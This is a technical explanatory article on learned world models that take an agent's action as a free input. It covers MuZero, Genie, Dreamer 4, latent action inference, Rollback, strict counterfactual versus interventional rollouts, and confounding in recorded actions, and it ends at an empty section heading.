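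When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, MuZero applies g once to obtain the new state and f once to evaluate it, then updates the averages along the path. It does this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari games. It then chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each candidate.

The prior is a probability for the agent's own action, and it saves effort, as Rabinowicz said such probabilities could. But the prior is an output of f, not g. It affects which actions the search tries, while g predicts the result of any action it receives, however low that action's prior.

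The actions passed to g can include illegal ones, because MuZero applies the list of legal moves only at the real position where the search starts. Deeper in the tree, the search can pass g an illegal move, but the prior makes this rare because f learned from games that contain no such moves. In two-player games, g also takes the opponent's moves as actions, and the search picks them by the same rule from the opponent's point of view. The opponent, whom the corridor definitions would have counted as part of the environment, therefore becomes another source of free inputs.

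To train the three functions, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game, applies h, and feeds the next five recorded actions through g. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the prior with each move's share of visits in the search at that point, so the prior learns to predict the search's result. Unlike Dreamer, MuZero doesn't reconstruct observations, so its predicted states need not correspond to any picture of the board. Trained this way, it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

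The corridor robot could keep its transition function when the goal moved from square 3 to square 1. Because MuZero leaves out reconstruction, its states only have to retain what helps to predict the rewards, values and policies of its original task, so they may lack information that a new goal would require. The loss for the prior also adjusts h and g, because the error passes back through all three functions. The agent's past policy has therefore influenced which facts the states contain, even though the dynamics function never outputs a probability for an action.

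### Genie: actions inferred from video

World Models, Dreamer and MuZero all learn from recorded actions, which most internet video lacks. A clip of somebody playing a platform game, for example, shows the character jump but not which button the player pressed. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a controllable model on 30,000 hours of such footage from hundreds of two-dimensional platform games.

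Their method is to infer a *latent action* from each pair of successive frames. An encoder E receives all the frames up to x_t and also the next frame, x_{t+1}, and returns a code ã_t. A decoder D then has to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the codes:

ã_t = E(x_1, …, x_t, x_{t+1})

x̂_{t+1} = D(x_1, …, x_t, ã_1, …, ã_t).

If the code could be as large as a frame, E could copy x_{t+1} into it. Genie prevents this by replacing E's output with one of eight stored vectors, so each code carries at most three bits. E therefore does best by encoding the most important change that D can't predict from the earlier frames, which in a platform game is often the player's latest action.

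A separate dynamics model, which makes up most of Genie's 11 billion parameters, learns to predict a compressed version of the next frame from the earlier frames and the codes. After training, Genie discards E and D but keeps the eight vectors. The user supplies a starting image and picks an integer from 0 to 7, the dynamics model generates the next frame, and the user picks again. Nobody knows in advance what each number does, so Bruce and colleagues compare using Genie to learning the buttons on a new controller. They report that each number means the same thing from one image to another.

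*Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* also measures how much the action codes affect the generated video. It compares video generated with codes inferred from a real clip and video generated with random codes, scoring both against the clip by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses in decibels how closely an image matches a reference. After four frames, PSNR was lower with random codes by 1.91 decibels in platform games and by 2.07 in robot videos, so the dynamics model does respond to its action input.

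Another test used CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly not in the training data. Bruce and colleagues labelled videos of expert play with Genie's codes and trained a policy to predict the expert's next code. They used as few as 200 samples of the expert's real actions to match codes to buttons. The policy solved as many levels as one trained directly on the real actions. The matching did not depend on what was on the screen, so each code must have meant roughly the same thing throughout the game.

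Genie contains no policy for the player, so a person or program outside the model must pick the action numbers. The first version ran at about one frame per second, too slow for ordinary play, and could draw on only 16 frames of memory.

### Is an inferred code an action?

Genie's encoder computes the code from the result of an action, which an agent doesn't yet know when it chooses the action. Suppose a latent action model learns from overhead video of the corridor robot. In square 2, the robot issues EAST, slips and rolls back to square 1. The video shows a move west, so the encoder gives it the same code as a successful WEST. The trained model would have one code that always moves the robot east and another that always moves it west. It would leave out the one-in-ten slips, so a planner using it would treat slipping as something the robot can choose to avoid.

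Motion that has nothing to do with the agent causes a similar problem, and researchers have studied it more closely. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, divide the state into a part that the agent controls and an "exogenous" part that changes by itself, such as traffic behind a robot arm. (This is a different use of the word from "exogenous action input", which means an action set from outside the model.) In the simplest version of their analysis, the next observation is

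o′ = o + q + ε,

where q is the change due to the action and ε is the change due to everything else. The encoder infers a code z from o and o′, and the decoder has to rebuild o′ from o and z. Suppose a car drives into view between the two frames. The decoder can't find the car in o, so it can only draw the car if z contains it. Lee and colleagues prove that in a linear model, where encoder and decoder only add up weighted inputs, the best solution by the standard loss always puts some of this unrelated change into the code. The code has limited room, so it then holds less about the action.

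They also tested LAPA, an existing latent action model, on pairs of robot videos in which two different robot bodies make the same movement. They gave the encoder the earlier frame from the first robot's video and the later frame from the second's. The decoder's output resembled the second robot, so the code had carried part of the future picture to the decoder. If the code had held only the movement, the decoder would have drawn the first robot in its new position. Compared with normal reconstruction, accuracy fell by 7.3 decibels when measured against the first robot's next frame, but by only 1.9 against the second robot's.

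The proof covers only linear models, but the swap test and a further experiment used ordinary nonlinear networks. In that experiment, a square moved around the top three rows of a four-by-four grid while the pixels in the bottom row flickered at random. As the flicker got stronger, the codes recorded more of it. The square followed a fixed path, so the current frame determined where it would go next. A decoder can learn to predict such moves without the code, so the code can describe the flicker instead. This would also apply to people with regular habits. If every player in the training videos jumps at every pit, the code doesn't need to represent the jump.

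*Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026) traces the failure to what the decoder has to predict. Adding distracting motion to videos of simulated robot tasks made the quality of the latent actions collapse with every type of network tried, and policies built on them almost never succeeded. When the distractions stayed in the inputs but were removed from the frame the decoder had to predict, the latent actions became as good as those from clean video, and success rates recovered. Internet videos have no clean copies, so the paper uses models that understand both images and text to supply a substitute target focused on the task.

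Lee and colleagues find that several other remedies work because they all push the encoder to give the same movement the same code, whatever is happening around it. One can show the encoder the same movement in two different settings, use image features that respond less to the background, or require the code to predict a few recorded actions. *Segment to Focus* (2026) seeks a method that learns the codes without recorded actions. Even there, the usual last step is to train a decoder on a small set of labelled examples to turn codes into real commands.

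How much this matters depends on who uses the model. For someone playing inside Genie, any code is an action, because the player acts only in the generated world. If code 3 moves both the character and a cloud, the player can move clouds. This is a bigger problem for a robot that plans with such a model, because it may select a code that moves its arm to the left and a bystander out of the way, and no motor command will do both.

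### Learning the controls from a few labelled hours

Dreamer 4 can learn from videos with or without recorded actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) replaced the recurrent state-space model with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The transformer reads a sequence of alternating actions and compressed video frames. Where a video has no recorded actions, the action slot contains only a learned vector that stands for "unknown".

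The model then has to predict both with and without an action. If it learned from the corridor robot's record in square 2, it should give square 3 a probability of 0.9 when the slot contains EAST and 0.74 when the slot is blank, which is the average over the robot's usual choices. The behaviour policy therefore affects the prediction only when the slot is blank.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap tested how many action labels this approach needs. They trained versions of the model on the same 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, recorded by paid players, but provided the mouse and keyboard actions for only part of it. Each version then generated 16 steps of video from a list of actions, and they compared the result with the real video using PSNR and SSIM, another measure of image similarity. The table scales accuracy so that 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is a model trained with all of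 them.

| Actions provided in training | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Overworld only, tested in the Nether and the End | 76% | 80% |

With action labels for about 4% of the video, the model closed 85% of the PSNR gap between training with no labels and training with all of them. It seems to learn how Minecraft works mainly from unlabeled video, and needs the labels to learn which on-screen changes the player controls.

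The last row shows whether this knowledge transfers. The Overworld is Minecraft's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans, while the Nether and the End are separate regions with different scenery, blocks and items. The model had trained on video from those two regions but never on their actions, and it still predicted the effects of actions there fairly well. An earlier version without that video did poorly in the Nether. The controls are also the same in every region, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to a different body, which a robot learning from videos of human hands would need.

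Dreamer 4 integrates its policy more closely with the world model than DreamerV3 did. After the transformer learns to predict video, training adds outputs for actions and rewards, along with a loss term for the probability of the recorded action. The same network then predicts both what the player will do and what will follow, with restricted internal connections to keep the two predictions separate. The final stage freezes the transformer and improves only the policy and value outputs in imagined rollouts. The resulting agent was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone.

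### Genie 2, 3 and 4: from key presses to captions

Later versions of Genie replaced the eight unlabelled codes with familiar controls. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that generates three-dimensional scenes and takes a keyboard and mouse action for every frame. The model has to infer that the arrow keys should move a robot and not the trees or clouds, the difficulty that Lee and colleagues analyse. The announcement reports that Genie 2 was trained on a large video dataset, but not whether the dataset included recorded key presses or how each key was linked to its effect.

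Genie 2 also uses *classifier-free guidance* to make its actions more effective. This technique usually compares a prediction made with the action to one made without it, and exaggerates the difference. A player may prefer the result because the character responds more reliably, but the model no longer samples from the transition function it learned. In square 2 of the corridor, an idealised version that doubled the action's influence would raise the chance that EAST reaches square 3 from 0.9 to about 0.97. A planner would then underestimate how often the robot slips. Parker-Holder and colleagues do not report how strong the guidance in Genie 2 is.

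Genie 3 (August 2025) runs in real time at 24 frames per second. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe a test in which DeepMind's game-playing agent SIMA pursued goals in the generated worlds. Genie 3 received SIMA's movements but not its goals, so the policy was completely outside the model, as in World Models.

Genie 3 also accepts typed instructions, such as a request to change the weather or add a character, which DeepMind calls promptable world events. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that the agent doesn't necessarily perform these events itself, and they list the narrow range of its direct actions as a limitation. Hafner and colleagues describe those actions as camera movement and one general "interact" button, and say they could not include Genie 3 in their Minecraft comparison for this reason. Genie 3 therefore has two free inputs, the typed instructions and the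 agent's actions, but only the second is limited to things an agent in the scene could do.

DeepMind presented Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 as a research preview for a few testers. It generates sound, including speech, and The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* reports more realistic human movement and better simulation of collisions and airflow. Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan got access on 18 November, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). Reports differ on how long a session can last. The Indian Express says scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, while Mynavi News, citing Google's model page, gives about one minute of continuous control. Google's Genie 3 service now allows sessions of up to three minutes.

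Users of Genie 4 move with a keyboard and mouse and change the scene by typing. According to DeepMind, quoted in NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026), Google's general-purpose AI model Gemini adapts the user's prompts to the scene and also "monitors and steers the scene" between them. Mynavi News describes a related setup in which a Gemini model divides a goal into steps, checks the generated frames to see whether each step has succeeded, and revises its plan.

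This makes it harder to tell what a user's action caused. In the corridor, the planner could compare EAST with WEST because nothing else in the calculation changed. If Gemini reacts to the user, the outcome of a key press includes that reaction. Two runs with the same key presses could also diverge because Gemini steered them differently. A researcher comparing actions would need to hold Gemini's instructions fixed or include them in the model.

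DeepMind's robotics demonstration replaces motor commands with text. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, a Gemini model writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. Mynavi News reports that one such simulation showed Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, playing draughts. The product page also includes a prompt in which a robot arm holds a pipette and dispenses liquid into a laboratory plate.

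A caption like this describes a result that a motor command might fail to achieve. If Genie 4 follows the caption, the liquid ends up in the plate, and the simulation doesn't show whether any motor commands would have put it there. The latent action model of the corridor had the same flaw, since its code for "east" meant arriving in the next square and couldn't represent a failed attempt to move there. A simulation driven by captions may still be useful for checking that the steps of a plan are in a sensible order, or for producing varied scenes to test a robot's vision. Estimating how often the robot would spill the liquid would require a model that takes the robot's motor commands as input.

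Google DeepMind's page doesn't give Genie 4's architecture, size or training data. It also doesn't specify whether the model learned its controls from recorded key presses, from latent actions or, like Dreamer 4, from a small labelled share of a much larger collection of video. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how far the keys in Genie 4 represent the player's actions and how far they also represent events that merely tended to happen at the same time.

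## Why imagined rollouts are cheap, and what kind of counterfactual they are

MuZero applies its model 800 times to choose one move in chess, and DreamerV3 improves its policy on imagined steps. Neither method would be practical if an imagined step used as many resources as a real one. Imagined steps use fewer for several reasons, two of which come from treating the action as a free input.

A single model covers every plan and every policy. The corridor's transition function has eight rows, one for each combination of the four squares and two commands. The two commands allow 32,768 different 15-step plans, and the same eight rows are enough to evaluate all of them. A robot without a model would have to try each plan in the real corridor several times because of the slips.

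Because the action is a free input, a rollout also doesn't need to simulate the agent. When the planner feeds in EAST, the model computes the next square but not what would lead the robot to issue EAST. The rollout therefore skips all the computation the robot would need to reach that decision.

The other savings would apply equally to a model that predicted the agent's actions along with everything else. A program can save the model's state and return to it later, which nobody can do with a real tower of blocks that has fallen. It can run many rollouts at once, because they don't affect one another. It can also predict latent states without turning them into images. Hafner and colleagues turn Dreamer 4's imagined training sequences into images only so that people can look at them.

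A program can also differentiate a neural network, which means calculating how a small change in any input would change the output. Suppose a plan sets a car's steering, accelerator and brake for 15 steps, or 45 numbers. To find each number's effect by trial, the planner would need 46 rollouts, one with the original plan and one with each number changed slightly. Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, finds all 45 effects with one pass forward through the model and one pass back. The planner can then adjust all 45 numbers at once.

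These effects are properties of the model, so they are wrong wherever the model is wrong. They are also awkward to use with commands like EAST and WEST, because no command lies between them. Dreamer 4 doesn't use these effects and instead learns, like DreamerV3, from how well its sampled actions turned out.

### Counting model calls

A planner that chooses among four actions and looks 15 steps ahead has 4^15, or about 1.07 billion, possible action sequences. Trying them all would take about 1.43 billion model calls, each applying the model to one state and action. This count assumes that sequences with the same beginning share the calls for it, and that the planner draws only one random outcome per action. In practice, a planner might sample 1,000 sequences, which takes 15,000 calls.

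The planner supplies all 15 actions itself in this calculation, but an agent that plans will usually plan again at every step, after seeing what happened. To simulate this replanning, each of the 15,000 imagined steps would need another planner making 15,000 calls of its own, or about 225 million in total. The planner inside the simulation would also have to replan at each step it imagines. Including that level brings the total to over 3 trillion, and there is no natural level at which to stop.

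| What the planner does | Model calls | Policy calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every sequence | about 1.43 billion | none |
| Samples 1,000 sequences | 15,000 | none |
| Samples 1,000 sequences and reruns a planner of the same size at each imagined step | about 225 million | none |
| Samples 1,000 rollouts in which a learned policy picks each action | 15,000 | 15,000 |

As the last row shows, most systems avoid the problem by using a learned policy network, which takes a state and returns an action in one call. It replaces the 15,000 calls of the inner planner. These policy calls can take very little compute. In the 2018 World Models system, the policy was several hundred times smaller than the network that predicted the next frame. In MuZero, the policy prior quickly estimates which action a further search would select at each imagined position. The estimate can differ from what the agent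 will actually choose when it gets there.

### What Dreamer 4 gained from imagined practice

The time a rollout takes depends on the speed of each call as well as the number of calls, and a single call to a large video model can be slow. Dreamer 4 generates each frame by starting with random noise and removing it in stages, each of which is a pass through the whole network. Models of this kind typically need 64 or more stages. Hafner and colleagues began with a 64-stage version that produced 0.8 frames per second on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

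Cutting the stages to four raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second but made the video much worse. Fréchet video distance, which measures how far generated video is from real video, rose from 306 to 875 (lower is better). Giving the network the size of each stage, and training it so that one large stage gave the same result as two stages of half the size, brought the distance back down to 329. Changes to the loss and the network's structure lowered it further. The final version still uses four stages per frame, has a distance of 57 and runs at 21 frames per second, just above Minecraft's own rate of 20 updates per second.

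Even at that speed, generating 15,000 frames one after another would take about 12 minutes, and the planner would see less than one second ahead in the game. The nested planner's 225 million frames would take about 124 days. Generating rollouts in batches would be faster, but a player has to act 20 times a second. Like DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 therefore generates its imagined rollouts during training and then acts from its policy.

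For this to work, the predictions have to depend correctly on the actions. Hafner and colleagues tested this by asking a person to complete 16 Minecraft tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4, five in the larger version of a rival model, Oasis, and none in another, Lucid-v1. In Oasis, after the player had placed a few blocks, the model generated large structures the player had never built. A planner can't learn much from a model like that, since the structure appears whether or not the agent builds it. They couldn't run this test on a fourth model, MineWorld, because it reaches two frames per second only if it receives the list of actions in advance. Neither a person nor a policy can then choose an action after seeing the latest frame.

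The main experiment tested whether imagined practice improves a policy that has never played the real game. Dreamer 4 learned only from the 2,541 hours of recorded play. Hafner and colleagues then ran it in 1,000 episodes of one hour each, starting every episode in a new random world with an empty inventory, and prompted it with a fixed series of intermediate tasks. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond.

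Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of episodes (seven out of 1,000). It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine them, in 29%, and reached each milestone up to the stone pickaxe in more than 90%. The best earlier agent of this kind, OpenAI's VPT, learned from 270,000 hours of video. It made sticks 53% of the time and rarely got further.

VPT learned by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to copy the recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues also cloned the players' behaviour with Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text, and this agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Imagined practice explains only part of the gap between that and Dreamer 4's 29%. Learning to predict video had already helped, since cloning worked better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model than from Gemma 3.

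The fairest comparison is between Dreamer 4 before and after its imagined practice, with the same network and recordings. Practice raised success rates and shortened the time to each milestone, and it helped most with the hardest items. So the agent learned something in the model that it couldn't get by copying human players, although it remains far behind human players. A penalty for departing from the cloned policy kept the agent close to familiar behaviour, which limits how far it can exploit the model's errors.

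Training the models still takes a lot of compute, and Hafner and colleagues used 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips to train theirs. Once a model is trained, each additional rollout takes comparatively little compute and avoids the time and risk of testing a half-trained agent in the real environment.

### Going back to a decision

A planner that saves the model's state can return to one decision and change only that. Suppose it wants 1,000 endings for a 15-step rollout, all branching after step 10. It can run the first ten steps once, save the state and continue from there each time, which takes 5,010 model calls instead of the 15,000 needed for separate rollouts.

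*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot training method based on this ability. Its world model predicts the view from three cameras and the positions of the robot's joints. The search starts from a point within a recorded attempt at a task, successful or not. From there, the robot's policy proposes two alternative movements, each just under two seconds long. The model simulates each movement and the actions the policy chooses next, until the task succeeds or the rollout reaches a limit. A separate network classifies the imagined video as a success or failure.

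The search then repeats this at other points, choosing each one with a rule much like MuZero's. It runs extra rollouts for decisions whose alternatives led to different results, because the policy learns nothing from a decision where every option succeeds or every option fails.

Each movement gets a label from 1 to 5 according to how often it led to success, relative to the best alternative at the same point. In one search on a curling task, two of three continuations succeeded after one opening movement, and one of three succeeded after the other. The second movement was half as successful as the first, so the formula in *Rollback* labels them 5 and 3. The policy trains on these labels, and the robot runs the latest version. The robot's new attempts go back into the search and also correct the world model.

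Luo and colleagues ran this for about eight hours with one robot and 48 Nvidia H200 chips, 40 of them for search. The total was about 384 chip-hours. They justify this much computation by pointing out that a laboratory can add more chips, whereas every real attempt occupies a robot and someone has to reset the scene afterwards.

The three tasks were pulling wooden blocks out of a tower without toppling it, tossing a ball into a bucket, and tabletop curling against a person. The main comparison was with RISE, a method that trains on forward rollouts without returning to earlier decisions. Luo and colleagues reproduced RISE on the same world model. They also ran Rollback with the world model frozen, so that the robot's new attempts didn't correct it.

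| Success rate | Blocks | Ball tossing | Curling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 58.67% | 28.89% | 52.59% |
| Rollback, world model frozen | 64.67% | 26.67% | 52.59% |
| Rollback | 69.33% | 40.00% | 64.44% |

The full method beat RISE by about 11 percentage points on every task, and it ended above the average of three human players at tossing and curling. With a frozen world model (the middle row), going back to earlier decisions gave no advantage over RISE on two of the three tasks, so much of the gain on those two tasks seems to have required a model that kept learning from the robot's own attempts. The samples are also small. Each method made 90 tosses, so the difference between 40% and 28.89% is ten successful throws.

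### A lost bet on a coin

Luo and colleagues call the alternative branches "counterfactual futures", Zidan and colleagues write of "counterfactual rollouts" in their survey, and Hafner and colleagues describe a person playing inside Dreamer 4 as interacting with it counterfactually. These uses are fine in everyday English, since none of these things happened, but the word has a narrower meaning in causal inference that most imagined rollouts don't fit.

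Suppose a gambler bets on heads and the coin lands tails. Would she have won if she had bet on tails? One way to answer is to return to the moment before the toss, change the bet and run the model forward. The model simulates a new toss, so the bet on tails wins half the time. But if the question is about the toss she actually saw, a bet on tails would certainly have won, because her choice of bet had no effect on how the coin landed.

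The 50% is the answer to an *interventional* question, what happens when someone sets the bet to tails, while the certain win is the answer to a strict *counterfactual* question, what would have happened on this occasion if the bet had been tails. Pearl's procedure for strict counterfactuals has three steps, the first of which a fresh rollout skips: inferring the chance events from what happened, changing the action, and working out the result with the chance events unchanged.

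To write this down, one has to separate the chance events from the rest of the model. Let

x′ = f(x, a, u),

where x is the state, a the action, x′ the next state and u everything that chance decides. The function f has no randomness of its own. A fresh rollout draws a new u every time. A strict counterfactual takes the observed transition o, works out which values of u could have produced it, and uses those:

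p(x′ | x, a, o) = ∫ p(u | o) · 1[x′ = f(x, a, u)] du.

The term 1[…] keeps only the values of u that lead to x′. For the gambler, the observed toss leaves only u = tails.

An ordinary world model contains the probabilities of the next state but not f and u, and different choices of f and u can give the same probabilities. Suppose the corridor robot was in square 2, issued EAST and slipped back to square 1. Whether WEST would have taken it to square 3 depends on what causes slips. If the wheels sometimes turn the wrong way whatever the command, they were doing so at that moment, and WEST would certainly have taken the robot to square 3. If the robot instead has a separate motor for each direction and the two fail independently, the slip is no evidence about the other motor, and WEST would have taken the robot to square 3 with probability 0.1.

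Both robots have the same transition function, so no amount of "state, action, next state" data would tell them apart, and even a perfect world model is not enough to answer the question. Treating the action as a free input lets us use the model to answer interventional questions, but strict counterfactuals need an additional assumption about how chance affects transitions.

By this test, the branches in *Rollback* are interventional. The formula for them samples each continuation anew, so two branches can differ because of the robot's movement or because of chance. When Luo and colleagues replayed the same recorded actions three times in their curling model, the three videos differed somewhat. Their method therefore averages over many continuations of each movement. When they used the result of a single rollout as the label instead, success at removing blocks fell from 69.33% to 59.33%.

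The same is true of a system with "counterfactual" in its name. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) write imagined futures with Pearl's do( ) and explain that they mean running alternative action sequences from a common starting point. Their work concerns a different weakness, which they call counterfactual collapse. In a maze where all the corridors look alike, turning left and turning right produce nearly the same image but lead to different places. A model trained to predict images may give both futures nearly the same latent state, which makes its action input of little use to a planner.

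Zhou and Zhang train their model to keep such futures apart. They measure this by how often the model places two action sequences with different outcomes further apart than two with the same outcome, where 0.5 is chance. In the maze, their model scored 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the best rival, and the planner's success rate rose from 67.3% to 78.9%. Training used hidden facts taken directly from the simulator to determine which outcomes differed, and a real robot would have to estimate those facts.

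### Learning from the same luck

A strict counterfactual is useful to an agent that learns from experience, because the agent has to judge past actions and luck makes that harder. A planner deciding what to do next has no use for one, since the chance events that will affect the outcome haven't happened yet.

Lars Buesing and co-authors took up this idea in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018), showing that any Markov decision process can be rewritten in the form above, with fixed functions and separate chance variables. A program can then infer the chance events behind a recorded episode and replay it under a different policy. They found that basing simulations on recorded experience in this way can improve both policy evaluation and the search for better policies.

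The corridor shows why this might help. Suppose the robot's wheels turn the wrong way on 10% of moves, but the rate in its model is 30%. Fresh rollouts will contain about three times as many slips as real moves do. If the robot instead replays 1,000 recorded moves with different commands, about 100 will contain a slip, because the slips come from the record. The model only has to predict correctly how a slip affects each command.

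*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses strict counterfactuals to train a policy. It starts from RLOO, a standard method that runs several trajectories from the same state, compares each one's reward with the average of the others, and makes an action more likely if its reward was above that average. But each trajectory has its own luck. Suppose luck adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 to every score, and jumping is worth one point more than standing still. The difference between the scores of one jump and one stand then has a standard deviation of about 14, which hides the one-point advantage. If both have the same luck, the difference is exactly one point.

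The new method, RLB, takes one real trajectory and predicts what would have happened with other actions and the same chance events. It needs a model that receives the observed transition as well as a state and an action. Kim and colleagues call this a counterfactual world model. They compare it to a program that edits a picture, and an ordinary world model to one that paints a new picture. In a game where obstacles arrive at random, an ordinary model has to learn which obstacles are likely. The counterfactual model can copy the obstacles from the observed transition, so its main task is to predict what the action changes.

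The two robots have identical transition functions, so nobody can tell which counterfactuals are the true ones. Kim and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter for training with this method. If the chance events are independent of the policy, the updates are correct on average for any f and u that reproduce the right transition probabilities, and a bad choice only makes them noisier. Finding out whether a particular accident was avoidable still requires choosing the right mechanism.

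RLB can also do worse than fresh rollouts. It helps when luck raises or lowers the score of every action together, as a run of easy obstacles would. In the coin bet, however, the toss determines which action is better. If all the imagined bets in one group share a toss that landed tails, tails scores higher in every comparison. The strict counterfactual is correct for that toss, but it gives the gambler no reason to bet on tails next time. The next group may share a toss that landed heads, which would favour heads just as strongly, whereas fresh tosses would partly cancel out within each group. Kim and colleagues use a game of this form to show that shared luck can increase the noise. For groups of four trajectories, they prove that RLB is less noisy than RLOO if the luck common to all actions varies at least 3.8 times as much as the luck that changes how actions compare.

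The first experiment matched the favourable case. An agent saw a number from −10 to 10 and had to choose the same number, but random noise shifted its choice before the game scored it. As the noise grew, RLOO got much worse while RLB still learned well. In the second experiment, many agents shared one reward, so each agent's "luck" was the behaviour of all the others. Counterfactual models were again easier to learn than ordinary ones, even with a large number of agents.

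Both of those experiments trained the counterfactual model on pairs of outcomes that shared the same chance events, which only a simulator can provide. For a more realistic test, Kim and colleagues used the game built into Google's Chrome browser, in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and avoids birds. They trained an ordinary model that, like Dreamer 4's, turns random noise into a frame. They ran it backwards from a real frame to recover the noise that would have produced it, then forwards from the same noise with a different action, such as "jump" instead of "stand". The obstacles mostly stayed where they were and the dinosaur moved.

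They trained policies with fresh and with counterfactual branches, taken either from the game itself or from a learned model. The table shows averages over 15 training runs.

| Source of the branches | Collisions per obstacle | Survival time |
|---|---|---|
| Game, fresh luck (RLOO) | 7.31% ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Game, same luck (RLB) | 3.29% ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Learned model, fresh luck (RLOO) | 7.89% ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
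| Learned model, same luck (RLB) | 3.77% ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

Counterfactual branches roughly halved the average collision rate. With fresh luck, the variation between runs was almost twice the average, which suggests that a few runs went very badly and most did not. The survival times overlapped a good deal. The main benefit of sharing luck in this game may therefore be that training fails less often. Counterfactuals from the learned model were nearly as useful as those from the game.

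The game also suits the method because obstacles arrive at random whatever the dinosaur does, and nothing important is off the screen. Kim and colleagues assume that the chance events at each step are independent of earlier ones and of the randomness in the agent's choices. They leave for future work the case where an unobserved factor persists from step to step and influences both the action and the outcome. Such factors often affect recordings of human drivers, because a driver can react to things the camera misses.

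## When recorded actions carry hidden information

Suppose a driver brakes whenever she sees a child about to step out from between two parked cars. The dashboard camera doesn't show the child until a second later, so in the recordings children tend to appear in the road just after the car brakes. A world model fitted to these recordings could learn to predict that braking makes a child more likely to appear. A planner using the model to keep clear of children would then be biased against braking.

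The child is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the recorded action and the outcome, as the patient's sex did in Pearl's drug figures. If the model's inputs leave out a confounder, P(outcome | action) can differ from P(outcome | do(action)). Planning requires P(outcome | do(action)), but fitting the record more closely only improves the estimate of P(outcome | action).

### A model that overvalues hugging bears

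*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows the size of the error with a small game called FuzzyBear. An agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It can hug the bear, which earns 1 for a teddy and −0.5 for a grizzly, or run away, which earns 0. In a second version, the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6.

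The plan "go to the forest, then hug" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 if the agent hugs whatever it meets. An agent that looks first, then hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, earns 0.5 on average, which is still less than it would earn by staying at home.

Suppose the agent learns a model that predicts the reward from the starting state and the two actions, with no input for the bear. The agent that produced the training data could see the bear. If it hugged every teddy and no grizzlies, every recorded hug earned 1, and the model predicts 1 for "forest, hug". If it hugged 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, nine out of ten recorded hugs involved a teddy, and the model predicts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. Either prediction is high enough that a planner using it will leave home.

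| Teddies hugged / grizzlies hugged | Model's prediction for "forest, hug" | True value of "forest, hug" | Agent's average reward per forest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.425 |
| 100% / 0% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Once teddies make up more than about 73% of the recorded hugs, the prediction passes 0.6 and the planner starts choosing the forest. So a model trained on an agent's recorded hugs gets worse as that agent gets better at telling bears apart.

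Writing s for the bear and π for the behaviour policy, the model learns

P(r | forest, hug) = Σ_s P(s | forest, hug) · P(r | s, hug),

where

P(s | forest, hug) = P(s) π(hug | s) / Σ_s′ P(s′) π(hug | s′).

The planner needs

P(r | do(forest), do(hug)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(r | s, hug).

The two differ only in how they weight the bears. The model multiplies each bear's probability by how often the old agent hugged that kind of bear. If the agent hugged both kinds equally often, π(hug | s) is the same for both and cancels, as in the first row of the table.

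Recorded visits that ended in a hug did earn 0.85 on average, so more data or a larger network would only confirm that figure. The record may not contain enough information to determine what hugging on command would earn. Suppose half the recorded visits say "hug, reward 1" and half say "run, reward 0". An agent that recognises grizzlies would produce this record, but so would an agent that flips a coin in a forest with no grizzlies. Hugging on command is worth 0.25 in the first forest and 1 in the second. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) makes the general point that demonstrations need not determine the effects of actions when there is hidden confounding, even for a learner that knows the exact probabilities behind the demonstrations.

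A model that takes the action as a free input can still use it to infer hidden information. The FuzzyBear model takes the action from outside, and its loss has no term for the action's probability. But training rewards the network for using the action as a clue about the bear, and the network still does this when a planner supplies the action. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical version of the mistake, in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes a patient more likely to be healthy.

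### Recording what the agent intended

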